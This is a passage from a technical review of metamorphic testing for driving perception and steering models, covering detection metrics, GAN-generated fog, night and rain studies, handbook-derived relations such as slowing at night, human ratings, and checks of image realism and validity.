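| Car | 0.95 | Car A | 0.90 | Kept |
| Car | 0.80 | None (the night frame has two bright spots there) | – | New |
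| Car | 0.70 | Car B | 0.67 | Kept |
| Car | 0.60 | Truck | 0.60 | Reclassified |
| Car | 0.40 | Car C | 0.80 | Kept |

The pedestrian has no box, so the test counts the pedestrian as lost. In total, it finds one lost, one new and one reclassified object. Both frames have five boxes, so counting boxes alone would not have revealed these differences.

### Average precision

These counts depend on the minimum confidence the tester sets for boxes. If the tester ignored boxes below 0.5, car C would be lost too. Average precision (AP) doesn't require a cut-off. For one class, the tester sorts the boxes from most to least confident and works down the list. After each box, the tester calculates precision (the share of boxes so far that are right) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

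In the example, the five car boxes are right, wrong, right, wrong and right. Precision at the three correct boxes is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/5, and each of them adds a third to the recall, so

AP for cars = (1 + 0.67 + 0.60) / 3 ≈ 0.76.

AP is 0 for both trucks and pedestrians. The mean over the three classes, called mean average precision (mAP), is about 0.25, compared with 1 on the sunny frame. The detector still found three of the five objects correctly, but mAP fell this far because every class has the same weight, however few objects it contains. A real test pools the boxes from thousands of frames, but a rare class can still distort the average.

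The tester needs a reference to score the detector's boxes against. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019), which inserts extra objects into images rather than changing the weather, uses the detector's own output on the original image. Any mAP below 100% is then a violation, and nobody has to label anything. The tester can instead reuse the labels that people drew on the original frame and report how far mAP falls. With labels, the tester can also find objects that the detector missed in both versions, and the detector doesn't lose points for finding a car at night that it overlooked by day. The GAN studies of fog, night and rain described below all use labels.

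Scores from different studies are hard to compare because the overlap threshold varies. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a tool for testing traffic-light detectors, averages the result over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, which is much stricter than using 0.5 alone.

### Stop signs and a hot camera

The idea of testing a detector on GAN images is as old as DeepRoad. *Intelligent Corner Synthesis via Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks*, which Yu and Li presented at the design-automation conference ASP-DAC in January 2018, a month before the DeepRoad preprint, uses a CycleGAN to produce "corner cases", conditions that are rare or expensive to record. Yu and Li name rain, fog and night as examples, but their experiment tested a camera running at high temperature. Their reference hot-camera images came from a physical model.

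They did not compare pairs of outputs. They wanted to estimate how often a stop-sign detector fails, and asked whether GAN images could replace most of a large test set. The detector was a cascade of three classifiers, in which each stage checks what the previous one accepted. The false-positive rates were:

| Test set | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Whole cascade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
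| 164,000 hot-camera images | 14.67% | 6.42% | 5.85% | 0.055% |
| 2,000 hot-camera images | 5.60% | 8.57% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 hot-camera and 162,000 GAN images | 14.76% | 5.27% | 4.78% | 0.037% |

With only 2,000 images, the detector appeared never to raise a false alarm. Adding the GAN images showed that it did, although the estimate of false alarms was still about a third too low.

The cascade's true-positive rate was 93.64% on all three test sets. Identical rates would be unlikely if the GAN had added thousands of stop signs, so perhaps the generated images only added scenes without signs. If so, the experiment does not show whether a stop sign remains recognisable after translation. A hot camera is also an easier case than snow, because nothing in the scene has to change.

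### Fog

In 2024 da Silva and Camargo Junior, in *Assessing the Impact of Fog on Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, tested YOLOv8, a widely used detector, on fog made by a CycleGAN. They took 9,900 labelled images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos, and used 7,892 for training and 2,008 for testing. They trained the detector on original images, on foggy ones or on both, and kept the original labels throughout. These are the results after the longer of two training runs, at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

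| Trained on | Tested on | Cars | Pedestrians | Traffic lights | Traffic signs | mAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Originals | Originals | 81% | 60.6% | 62.2% | 67.4% | 67.8% |
| Originals | Fog | 24.7% | 18.5% | 0.5% | 1.7% | 11.4% |
| Fog | Fog | 68.7% | 39.1% | 46% | 45.1% | 49.7% |
| Fog | Originals | 38.2% | 33.8% | 1.6% | 4.8% | 19.6% |
| Both | Fog | 66.9% | 38.9% | 42.9% | 43% | 47.9% |

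The detector trained on the originals lost nearly every traffic light in the fog. The obvious suspicion is that the CycleGAN had erased them, but the third row is evidence against this. A detector trained on foggy images reached 46% on the same lights, so many of them must have left some trace in the picture. (The trace may be the kind of faint pattern that Chu and colleagues found in CycleGAN's images, which a detector could learn to use.)

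The 1.6% score in the fourth row is harder to explain, because a detector that can find traffic lights in fog should have little trouble without it. Da Silva and Camargo Junior conclude that training in bad conditions does not prepare a model for good ones. Alternatively, the detector may have learned to recognise some peculiarity in how the CycleGAN draws lights and signs. If so, the collapse in the second row came partly from the unfamiliar drawing style and not only from the fog.

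### Night and rain

Xu, Souly and Brahma (2021) did a similar test for night in *Reliability of GAN Generated Data to Train and Validate Perception Systems*, using images that Volkswagen's research centre in California recorded on highways. They trained YOLOv5, an earlier detector of the same family, on 3,511 daytime images. They then used a CycleGAN to turn 149 other daytime images into night images, and collected 149 real night images for comparison.

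The detector's mAP was 0.188 on the translated night images and 0.205 on the real ones, while similar detectors scored around 0.64 on real daytime images. The two night averages are close only because large differences between the classes cancel out. Cars scored 0.392 on the translated images and 0.189 on the real ones, while large vehicles scored 0.051 and 0.132, and motorbikes 0.119 and 0.294. The motorbike scores make up a third of each average but are based on just 21 motorbikes in one set and 12 in the other. Xu and colleagues suspect that the two sets contained different traffic, and they call the result inconclusive.

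One error did appear in both sets. The detector sometimes marked only the lower half of a truck and called it a car, probably because the test car's headlights lit only that part. This error is awkward to count because a box around exactly the lower half of a truck has an IoU of 0.5 with the box around the whole truck. A difference of a few pixels therefore decides whether the tester records one reclassified truck or a lost truck and a new car.

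*Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (Tremblay, Halder and colleagues, 2020) compares a CycleGAN with a physics-based simulation of rain. The simulation calculates the path of each large raindrop and adds haze that thickens with distance, but leaves the road dry. The CycleGAN makes the road wet and the sky gloomy, but draws hardly any falling rain. The paper also combines the two by drawing simulated rain over the CycleGAN's wet scenes.

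They translated 4,449 clear frames from the driving dataset nuScenes and ran the detector YOLOv2 on them. The CycleGAN's rain lowered mAP about as much as extremely heavy simulated rain (100 mm per hour). Combining the CycleGAN with simulated rain lowered it much more. On a subset of 1,000 frames, mAP was 34.6% in clear weather, 20.4% in simulated rain at 200 mm per hour, and 7.5% when the combined method added rain at 100 mm per hour. A test that includes only the falling rain or only the wet road may therefore greatly underestimate how much a detector's accuracy drops when both are present.

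Some of the damage probably comes from the CycleGAN's mistakes. Its rainy training photographs were taken with drops on the lens, and it learned to blur the whole image. Tremblay and colleagues note that real rain blurs only the distant parts of a scene. The blur is likely to harm detection of small objects most. In one frame, the CycleGAN also added a pole's reflection to the road where there was no pole.

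Newer generators can also search for difficult weather. Song and colleagues describe a method by Jiang and colleagues that identifies conditions that affect detection, such as fog, rain and time of day. A genetic algorithm then combines words for these conditions into prompts for Stable Diffusion, balancing how hazardous the scenes are against how many conditions they cover. The method can transform existing images or generate new ones from text alone. A scene generated from text has no original frame to compare the output with or take labels from.

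### Objects that the translator erases or invents

Objects that the GAN removes or adds matter more when testing a detector than a steering model, because a detector's expected output lists each object separately. A steering model's output would rarely change because a distant pedestrian disappeared.

In the five-object example, suppose the GAN erased the pedestrian, and the two bright spots beside the road are headlights it added. The detector was then right to report no pedestrian, and it was reasonable to take the headlights for a car. If the tester corrects the labels to match the night frame, AP for cars rises from 0.76 to 0.95, the pedestrian class drops out of the average, and mAP rises from 0.25 to about 0.48. The detector's output is the same in both calculations, and its only clear mistake is on the truck.

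Translators do make such changes. *Let There be Light* (2021), which translates traffic-camera images from night to day, reports that CycleGAN made black vehicles disappear and that other networks added vehicles that were not in the original. For day-to-night translation, *Bridging Day and Night* (2026) found that existing methods add patches of light to the background, which lead to false detections.

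Small objects are also the easiest to lose through a slight shift. If a translator moves everything sideways by four pixels, the car with the 100 × 60 box still has an IoU of 0.92. A distant pedestrian whose box is 10 pixels wide falls to 0.43 and counts as lost, even if the detector locates the pedestrian perfectly in the translated image.

However, a tester can't blame the translator for every new box at night. Lu and colleagues mention that Tesla's Autopilot once mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light and slowed down on a highway. If a GAN adds an ordinary street lamp and the detector reports a traffic light, that is a real detector error, even though the original scene had no lamp. If the added lamp looks like a traffic light, the detection matches the picture and the label is wrong. Someone has to look at the frame to tell which happened.

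Lu and colleagues largely avoid the problem by laying rain, snow and fog filters over the image instead of redrawing it. The traffic lights stay in place, although a snowflake may cover one. They change the lights themselves only in separate tests, which use a different relation. In those tests, if the tool turns a red light green, the detector's output should change from red to green. Four detectors lost 39.8% of their mAP on average, but that figure covers all twelve kinds of change, including blur, overexposure and moved lights. The drawback is lower realism, since people judged 27.9% of the images unnatural.

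Xu and colleagues changed the cycle loss to help CycleGAN preserve vehicles better, giving errors on vehicles ten times the weight of errors on the background. They evaluated the change by training a detector on the translated images, and its mAP on real night images rose only from 0.445 to 0.455. They did not count how many vehicles the translation preserved.

### Training a detector is a different use

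Most work on detectors and translated weather uses the translated images for training. *SUSTechGAN* (2024), for example, adds generated rain and night images to YOLOv5's training data and then measures the detector on real photographs. Such studies test whether the images are useful for training, but not whether a detector's failure on one of them is a real failure or an artifact of the translation.

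Xu and colleagues used the same CycleGAN for both training and testing a detector. Adding 3,511 translated night images to the training data raised the detector's mAP on real night images from 0.205 to 0.445, but their attempt to use translated images as a test was inconclusive. Cars erased from a few of the thousands of training images may do little harm, because the detector also learns from the correct examples, whereas each car erased from a test image counts as a miss.

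Translation errors can outweigh the benefit even in training. In *Bridging Day and Night*, detectors trained on the output of some translators did worse at night than a detector trained only on daytime images. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) notes that images from newer diffusion models can look convincingly like night and still contain small structural changes that make the daytime labels unreliable.

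## Should a driving model's output stay the same when the weather changes?

An object detector should find the same cars in rain as in sunshine, because rain does not change what the objects are. The equal-output relation is harder to justify for steering, since people drive differently in bad weather. Even if a translation shows exactly the same road under convincing snow, the tester still has to know that the right steering angle has not changed.

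### Steering, speed and grip

The argument for equal steering is mostly geometry. A car with L metres between its axles follows a bend of radius R if its front wheels turn by about

angle = arctan(L / R).

For L = 2.8 and R = 100 this gives 1.6°, and the formula contains nothing about the weather. Speed is another matter. To stay on the bend, the car needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R, and the tyres can provide at most μg, where μ measures their grip on the road and g is 9.81 m/s². The highest possible speed is therefore

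v = √(μgR).

With μ = 0.8, a typical value for dry asphalt, this is 28 m/s, or about 100 km/h. With μ = 0.2, typical of packed snow, it is 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h. A driver who takes the bend at 40 km/h can steer much the same way on both surfaces. At 80 km/h, the car leaves the snowy road at any steering angle, so it is reasonable to expect equal steering only if something else slows the car down.

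Snow can also hide the lane markings, and drivers may then follow the tyre tracks of earlier cars. If the tracks run half a metre to one side and the driver moves over to them within 30 metres, the front wheels turn by only about 0.4°. The steering wheel turns by about 5° if its ratio to the front wheels is 14.4 to 1, which is within an error bound of 10° at the steering wheel.

### What a violation proves about the model

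Suppose the right angle really is the same in both images, and call it a. If the model's error is e_sun on the original and e_rain on the rainy version, a cancels out when the tester subtracts the outputs:

f(x) − f(τ(x)) = (a + e_sun) − (a + e_rain) = e_sun − e_rain.

The test therefore measures the gap between two errors. These are the results for four invented models at a bound of 10°:

| Error in sunshine | Error in rain | Difference | Violation? |
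| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12° | 0° | 12° | Yes |
| 0° | 12° | 12° | Yes |
| 6° | −6° | 12° | Yes |
| 12° | 12° | 0° | No |

As in the earlier five-frame example, a violation does not show which output is wrong, and a model that is equally wrong in both kinds of weather passes the test.

When the bound ε is 10° and the correct steering angle is the same in both conditions, a violation means that at least one output is wrong by more than 5°. If the weather shifts the correct angle by a small amount c, the test is weaker but still useful, because at least one output must be wrong by more than (ε − c)/2. For the driver who moves over to the tyre tracks, that is 2.5° instead of 5°.

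DeepTest offers some evidence on how often the sunny output is the wrong one. Tian and colleagues flagged changed images whose outputs were too far from the human driver's steering angle. The mean squared error was 0.41 on those images and 0.035 on their originals. Their rule selects changed images with large errors but doesn't favour accurate originals, so the change to the image probably caused the error in most of these cases. Zhang and colleagues also had human steering angles for their Udacity frames and could have made the same comparison for DeepRoad's violations, but they report only totals.

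### Rules from drivers' handbooks

A tester can also write a relation that requires the car to slow down at night. *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) presents RMT, a tool in which testers write relations as if-then sentences, such as "If the driving time changes into night, then the ego-vehicle should slow down". The ego-vehicle is the car under test. This rule comes from German advice to drive more slowly in the dark because drivers cannot see as far ahead. Two more rules come from New South Wales and California handbooks, and Deng and colleagues wrote the other four themselves.

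RMT parses the sentence, matches its nouns to a list of things found on roads, and works out whether to add, remove or replace something. It then picks an image generator. To add pedestrians and signs, RMT pastes cut-outs from other photographs at the roadside. To remove lane lines or replace buildings, it edits a map that labels every pixel, then redraws the scene with a GAN called Pix2pixHD. For night and other changes of weather or light, it uses UNIT, trained on the BDD100K driving videos. RMT skips unsuitable frames, such as those where another object is already where the new one would go.

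Deng and colleagues trained three networks, Epoch, VGG16 and ResNet101, on the driving dataset A2D2, with separate versions for steering and speed. They tested them on 942 images from one of the dataset's 15 recordings. The last three columns give the share of pairs that broke each rule.

| Rule | Pairs | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian appears at the roadside: slow down | 532 | 55% | 9% | 13% |
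| Speed-limit sign appears: slow down | 425 | 57% | 9% | 15% |
| Pedestrian appears: slow down by at least 30% | 532 | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| Pedestrian appears, then comes closer: slow down, then slow down more | 335 | 71% | 34% | 22% |
| Day becomes night: slow down | 942 | 93% | 29% | 24% |
| Lane lines disappear: same steering | 476 | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Buildings become trees: same steering | 604 | 1.5% | 42% | 0% |

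Any drop in speed, however small, satisfies the night rule. A model whose speed went up or down at random would break the rule on about half the pairs. Epoch broke it on 93%, so it almost always predicted the same speed or a higher one in the dark. VGG16 and ResNet101 usually slowed down, but by different amounts. When Deng and colleagues required a drop of at least 10%, VGG16's violation rate rose from 29% to 69%, while ResNet101's rose only from 24% to 27%. When they required 30%, the rates were 92% for VGG16 and 62% for ResNet101. The German advice gives no figure for how much slower to drive, so the tester has to choose the threshold.

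Rules that require the output to change also detect a model whose output is constant, which passes under the equal-output relation. A model that always predicts the same speed would break the night rule on every pair. Epoch comes close to this pattern, with very few violations of the steering rules and a great many of the speed rules. Deng and colleagues suspect that its simple design makes its predictions conservative. Its steering and speed versions are separate networks, so the comparison is only approximate, but a tester using only equal-steering rules would have ranked Epoch near the top.

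The lane-line rule is harder to defend than the night rule. On a narrow road the edges still show where to drive, but on a wide one the markings may be the only sign of where a lane runs, so some of VGG16's violations may be a sensible reaction to missing information. The rule would also give a perfect score to a model that ignores lane markings.

### A bound of 1.39°

For the steering rules, Deng and colleagues wanted a tolerance comparable to DeepRoad's 10°. They took DeepRoad's angles to run from −180° to 180° at the steering wheel. Their own run from −25° to 25° at the front wheels, so they scaled the bound down:

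10° / (180/25) = 1.39°.

If they are right about DeepRoad's range, its counts at 40° are easier to believe, since a 40° change at the steering wheel is not extreme. But they divided steering-wheel angles by 14.4 to prepare their training data, and 10° divided by 14.4 is 0.69°, half the bound they used.

Both figures are small compared with the three networks' average error on normal images, which ranged from 2.65° to 2.73°. A violation at 1.39° means only that at least one of the two outputs is wrong by more than 0.7°, which is true of many outputs on unaltered frames. Deng and colleagues write that larger bounds made little difference, but VGG16's lane-line violations fell from 16% to 5% at the next looser bound in their results.

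Deng and colleagues also tested the usual relation for rain, which expects steering to stay the same, with rain from three sources. One was an image filter like DeepTest's, one was UNIT as in DeepRoad, and one was UGATIT, a newer translation network. The numbers of violations among 942 pairs were:

| Source of the rain | Epoch | VGG16 | ResNet101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter | 2 | 501 | 0 |
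| UNIT | 11 | 541 | 1 |
| UGATIT | 20 | 546 | 2 |

They conclude that a more advanced generator exposes more abnormal behaviour. Violation counts do rise as the generators become more advanced, but worse images can also cause more violations. The counts differ far more between driving models than between generators. VGG16 broke the rule on more than half the pairs even with a simple filter, and it also changed its steering on 42% of pairs when trees replaced buildings. It seems to be sensitive to almost any change in the scene, so its violations may have little to do with rain in particular.

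This is still useful to know because the networks' accuracy on ordinary images did not reveal it. All three were about equally accurate on those images, and VGG16 was very slightly the best, even though its steering depended so much on the background.

Equal-steering relations for rain, snow and darkness remain in use. *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Luu and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the established relations and adds new ones that compare two strengths of the same weather, such as light and heavier rain. Both images in such a pair are artificial, so the output is less likely to change merely because only one image was altered. The number of violations depends on the threshold here too. Across all 75 new relations, which also cover other cars and objects, Chauffeur's average share of violations was 37.8% at the strictest setting and 0.4% at the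 loosest.

### Do drivers agree with the rules?

Deng and colleagues used human ratings to check whether the outputs that broke their rules were bad. They recruited 64 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded the three with less than a year's driving experience. The others viewed 345 image pairs with VGG16's output for each image. They rated how real the altered image looked and how reasonable the new output was, both on scales from 1 to 7, without knowing which outputs broke a rule.

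The images scored fairly well for realism, averaging about 6 for added pedestrians and signs, above 5 for night scenes and missing lane lines, and about 4.7 for scenes where trees had replaced buildings.

The rules did worse at matching drivers' judgement. Outputs that broke them should have received low ratings, but for most rules the median was 6, on the "reasonable" side of the scale. The exceptions were the tree rule, where violations averaged 4, and the night rule, where they averaged 5, so raters still leaned towards accepting a car that did not slow down at night.

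Deng and colleagues point out that the sample contained few violations, which made up about 5% of the sampled pairs for the pedestrian rules and 7% for the lane-line rule, compared with 31% for trees and 35% for night. This is a good reason to distrust the ratings for pedestrians and lane lines, but it doesn't support the conclusion by Deng and colleagues that raters saw the violations as likely errors. They report that raters found the violations more reasonable on average than the outputs that followed the rules.

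The zero threshold may explain part of this. If the predicted speed rises from 50 to 50.5 km/h after dark, the pair breaks the rule, but few drivers would object. A car already going slowly by day may also not need to slow down further. The ratings are noisy as well. The workers earned 50 cents for a task of about 15 minutes, and their agreement on what was reasonable averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

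### AutoMT

Writing such rules by hand is slow, so *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write them. Three models read 38 German and 72 Californian traffic rules and rewrite each as a relation that specifies the type of road, the change to the scene and the expected behaviour. A further check selects the most consistent version. To test a driving model, the system uses a vision-language model to describe a short video clip, then looks for a relation that fits the clip. Image-editing tools make the change, and a video generator turns the edited frame into a new clip.

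Three experts in metamorphic testing judged whether the relations matched the traffic rules, and more than 93% of their ratings were positive for both regions. They objected to a relation that required a car to slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears, which is wrong if the car is already driving more slowly. They also objected to one that required the car to keep its speed at a green light, which is wrong if it is standing still. Liang and colleagues deal with this by matching relations to clips in which the car's speed makes them valid.

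Image editing is the system's weak point. Only 41% of the German test cases and 48% of the Californian ones passed its automatic validity checks. Most failed because the requested change did not show up properly in the picture. Test cases based on nine human-written relations passed more often in Germany (50%) but less often in California (39%). Six driving models violated AutoMT's relations in 9% to 28% of the valid cases, depending on the model and region.

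Fifteen licensed drivers then judged 118 of the valid cases. They rated realism at 3.61 out of 5 on average, with only fair agreement (κ = 0.27, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). They also judged whether the model's speed or steering was reasonable in the new clip:

| | Drivers saw a violation | Drivers saw none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relation violated | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Relation satisfied | 19.0% | 36.9% |

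Drivers and the relations agreed on 66.2% of cases, but given how often each reported violations, chance alone would produce agreement on about 50%. Drivers saw no violation in a third of the cases that the relations flagged, and the relations missed about four in ten of the violations that drivers saw.

In one false alarm, the system added snow and the model kept its speed, which broke the relation, but the drivers thought the conditions were safe enough. Liang and colleagues attribute the drivers' judgment to driving habits and maintain that a car should, in principle, slow down in snow. In one missed violation, the system added a red light and the model slowed down as the relation required, but the drivers expected it to stop. Both mistakes occurred because "slow down" doesn't specify how much, and the right amount depends on how bad the snow is or what the traffic light shows.

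*Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving* (2024) responds to such complaints with the general point that relations don't have to be complete or perfect to reveal undesirable behaviour. This is convincing for debugging, where two useful alarms out of three is a good yield if someone reviews them all. It is less convincing when a tester reports the number of violations as a measure of safety, because that number includes false alarms and omits missed cases.

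Another way to handle imperfect relations is to compare two versions of the same driving system. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* does this in the CARLA simulator, with relations that include slowing down at night and in rain. Its method searches for scenes in which an updated version breaks a relation by a different amount from the original. If a relation is slightly too strict, it is too strict for both versions, so some of the error should cancel out.

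### Human performance as the standard

Another approach considers how much bad weather a person could cope with. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes that if a change in an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the vision system's decision either. The paper sets two requirements for all changes that people tolerate. For correctness, the system must be at least as accurate on the changed images as on the originals. For consistency, it must keep its original answers as often as it does when the images have barely changed. Only the correctness requirement needs labelled images. DeepRoad's relation resembles the consistency requirement but doesn't limit how severe the weather may be.

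Hu and colleagues looked for the limits by showing images to about 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk for a fifth of a second each and asking whether they contained a car. The images covered eight kinds of change, including blur, lower contrast, brightness changes and artificial frost. The researchers used a standard measure of image quality to score each image from 0, for no visible damage, to 1, for almost no surviving visual information. With frost, people's accuracy dropped significantly only at a score of 0.84, and their consistency only at 0.91.

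None of 13 image-recognition networks met the requirements with 95% confidence, though some came close. In frost, the accuracy of the widely used ResNet50 fell only from 99.6% to 99.1%. Networks also ranked differently on the two requirements, correctness and consistency. On images damaged by JPEG compression, one network came second of seven on correctness and last on consistency. Consistency was therefore a poor substitute for correctness even in this simple task.

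To apply this standard to a weather test, the tester would first show people the translated frames to find out when they can no longer see where the road goes. For example, a test of 1,000 snowy frames might produce 200 violations. If people can't see where the road goes in 150 of the frames, and 120 of the violations occur there, the other 850 frames contain 80 violations. Excluding the 150 frames lowers the failure rate from 20% to 9.4%, and the remaining failures are much harder to excuse. This might remove many of TACTIC's most extreme snowy night scenes from the count. The developer would still have to decide what the car does in those scenes, but the test would no longer require it to steer as it does in sunshine.

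Hu and colleagues' thresholds cannot be applied directly to driving models. They are for recognising cars, and even for that task they varied between image collections. In small, low-resolution pictures, the accuracy threshold for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. The damage score suits blur, noise and changes of brightness, whereas a GAN that adds snow also changes shapes and textures. Seeing one still image for a fifth of a second is also a poor imitation of driving, where people watch the road continuously and can slow down to gain time.

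A closer equivalent would have drivers steer through the original and translated clips in a simulator. The spread of their steering angles would provide an error bound, and the test would exclude weather so severe that they could no longer follow the road. This would address the objection about hidden lane markings, because the expected output would come from what drivers do when they cannot see the markings. The test would still need a separate rule for speed to account for grip, because drivers should slow down on an icy road even when they can see it clearly.

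## Do the translated images look real, and do they still show the same scene?

Whichever relation testers choose, they assume that the translated frame shows believable weather on the original road. This requires both realism and validity, which are separate conditions. Realism is how closely an image resembles a real photograph, while validity is whether it shows a possible driving scene in which the expected output is still right.

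A realistic image can still be invalid if it no longer shows the same scene. In one example from *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, a generator restyled a straight road and made it turn left. A model that steers left on that image is correct, but a test that requires the same steering on both images would count a violation. DeepTest's fog has the opposite problem. It looks artificial, but the road is unchanged, so the driver's original steering angle still applies.

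A violation is not evidence against the model if the translated image is invalid. If the image is valid but unrealistic, the violation may reveal a genuine weakness, though perhaps one that no real weather would trigger.

### Surveys of realism

To test realism, Li and colleagues surveyed 12 people from industry and 22 students online. They compared TACTIC with DeepRoad, DeepTest and the driving simulator PreScan, using 20 images from each. Each question paired a generated image with a real one, and respondents chose the more realistic image or answered that both or neither were realistic.

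Participants could not tell the generated image from the real one in 44% of TACTIC's pairs and 41% of DeepRoad's. For the older methods, they judged the real scene more realistic in 94% of DeepTest's pairs and 86% of PreScan's. The gap between the older methods and the other two is too wide to be due to chance. The difference between TACTIC and DeepRoad could be due to chance, since three percentage points are about 20 answers out of 680, and Li and colleagues call the two tools comparable.

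Another question was which weather or light each generated image showed, with "unrealistic" as one of the options. TACTIC and DeepRoad again did better than DeepTest and PreScan. Neither question was about the road, so an image could have scored well on both even if MUNIT had turned a straight road into a snowy bend.

The ranking is almost the reverse of what a tester would expect for validity. PreScan and DeepTest came last, although a tester has the most reason to trust the roads in their images. PreScan is a simulator that draws its images from a known road layout, and DeepTest's weather filters don't change the layout of the original photograph.

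The overall rating also depends on which images people saw. TACTIC made more than 112,000 frames for Dave-orig alone, and Li and colleagues do not explain how they picked the 20 in the survey. If they spread them evenly over the five conditions, only four showed snow at night, the condition with the most large errors. Those four could look much worse than the rest without changing the overall rating much. A more useful survey would compare images that caused violations with images that did not. If people found the violating images less realistic, poor image quality would probably explain some of the violations.

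Machiraju and Balasubramanian asked ten people to judge fog generated to mislead a steering model, with photographs of real fog for comparison. On average, 48% found the CycleGAN fog real enough, and 44% found the DistanceGAN fog real enough. The raters also compared this fog with ordinary fog from the same networks, and 43% preferred the misleading version for CycleGAN and 48% for DistanceGAN. Machiraju and Balasubramanian conclude that the quality is comparable, but ten people are too few to establish that. If each gave a single answer, the margin of error around 43% would be about 30 percentage points in either direction.

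None of the ten had seen the clear original, so they could not have noticed a missing car or a shifted lane. This is a pity, because the paper has a good definition of validity, called "task-perceptual similarity". A changed image is a fair test if people would give the same answer on both versions, even when the two look different. For steering, people would have to steer the same way in the foggy frame as in the clear one. Machiraju and Balasubramanian argue that they would, but did not test this by asking people to choose a direction.

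The drivers who rated images from RMT and AutoMT judged realism and the car's behaviour, but not whether the rest of the scene had stayed the same. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) has a better questionnaire, in which raters score realism and separately decide whether the original label still applies, with "unsure" as an allowed answer. The share of "unsure" answers measures how ambiguous the images are. In a weather test, raters could judge whether the road still goes the same way. Many "unsure" answers for a frame would suggest that people cannot see the road in it, which a realism score would not show.

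### How often are generated tests invalid?

Riccio and Tonella count valid images most carefully, though their five test generators alter digits, house numbers and pictures of pizza, not weather. They call an image valid if a person can confidently give it some label from the classifier's domain. A 5 that has become a clear 1 is valid by this definition, so they check separately whether the original label still applies, and a weather test needs both checks.

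Two people judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella left out images on which the two disagreed. On average, people accepted 96% of the digits and about 81% of the house numbers as valid. But only 38% of the valid house numbers still showed the original digit, so most of the classifier's supposed errors on them were not misclassifications.

The share of valid images depended heavily on how they were generated. At least 96% of the images from DLFuzz, which adds slight noise to the pixels, were valid in each of the three collections. Only 60% of Sinvad's pizza pictures were valid. Like Sinvad, a tool called Feature Perturbations works inside a generative network, but it keeps the network's internal values within the range that occurred in training. All 20 of its pizza pictures were valid and still showed pizza. Riccio and Tonella think this limit probably explains the difference from Sinvad.

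*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) tested a limit of this kind. The method pulls each latent code towards the average, and a setting ψ controls how far, with ψ = 1 leaving the code unchanged. Human raters accepted 11 of 25 generated digits (44%) at ψ = 1 and 80% at ψ = 0.6. Much lower values risk making the images too similar to expose many faults. A similar limit would be easy to add to TACTIC by shrinking MUNIT's style vectors towards zero, but it is unclear whether this would help, since the evidence comes from two raters judging digits.

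### Automatic validators

People cannot check hundreds of thousands of frames, so Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators, SelfOracle and the checker by Dola and colleagues. Both use a network trained on the same data as the classifier, and reject images that this network reconstructs poorly. They accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people on 78%.

The 78% is less impressive than it sounds. In the detailed results, people judged a total of 95 images invalid. Thirty of these were house numbers from one generator, DeepJanus, and Dola and colleagues' validator rejected all 30, while SelfOracle rejected 29. But DeepJanus draws house numbers in black and white, and both validators rejected nearly all of them, including 46 that people could read. Of the other 65 invalid images, Dola and colleagues' validator caught ten and SelfOracle none.

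The agreement is high mainly because most of the images were valid. Both validators accepted every pizza picture, for example, and scored 87% because 87% of those pictures were valid.

According to Riccio and Tonella, the failures occur because these validators compare an image's small-scale features with those of the training data, while people judge what the image shows. A jumble of familiar textures can therefore pass. DeepRoad's module for rejecting unfamiliar images has a similar limitation because it also measures distance from the training images.

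A validator trained on sunny frames would probably reject even real snow, so the tester would have to train it on snowy frames. Song and colleagues describe a metamorphic test that adds fog of varying density and direction, then passes each image to a validator that checks its realism. This check could remove images with unrealistic fog, but it cannot establish that the road is unchanged.

### Measures of image quality

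Developers of translation networks often report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It uses Inception, an existing image-recognition network, to turn each image into a list of features, and then compares the features of the real images with those of the generated ones. For a single feature, the distance is

FID = (μ_real − μ_gen)² + (σ_real − σ_gen)²,

where μ is the feature's average over a collection and σ its standard deviation. If a feature averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2 in real snow, and 6 with a standard deviation of 1 in generated snow, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. The full formula covers all the features together and includes how they vary with one another. Lower is better.

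The calculation does not use the original sunny frames, so the earlier example's network, which swapped straight roads and bends, would score as well as one that preserved the scene.

*Unpaired Image Translation via Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2022) discusses this weakness in a related measure, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares the same kind of features without assuming they follow a bell-shaped distribution. When networks translated frames from the video game GTA into the style of real street photographs, several added trees in the sky and Mercedes hood ornaments. The ornaments presumably came from the car that took the real photographs, so they may well have improved the KID score. The paper therefore also uses segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as road, sky, car and so on, because a tree in the sky directly lowers the segmentation score.

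Newer image generators can still change the content of a scene. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) reports that image editors including NanoBanana and GPT-Image-1 did not keep scene content consistent in preliminary trials. The researchers judged such editors poorly suited to their testing tool and tried an older restyling method instead. They measured its realism with FID and KID, neither of which reliably detects inconsistent content.

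The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two individual images, one small window at a time. Apart from small constants that prevent division by zero, the score for a window is

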